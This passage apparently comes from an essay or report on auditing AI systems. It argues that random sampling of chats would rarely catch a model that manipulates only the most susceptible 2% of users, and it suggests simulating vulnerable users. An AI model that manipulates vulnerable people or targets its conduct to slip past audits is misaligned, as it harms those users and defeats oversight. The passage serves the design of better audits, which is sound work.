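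Such rules are hard to enforce when every user sees something different. Matz and colleagues point out that an auditor could hardly reconstruct everything a person had been shown. A remark about careless emails looks harmless on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares what anxious and calm users received. Random checks would be a weak safeguard against a model that manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of users. An auditor who read the chats of 100 random users would find two such people on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. Auditors would do better to seek out or simulate vulnerable users, which would require a reasonably accurate way to recognise who is vulnerable.
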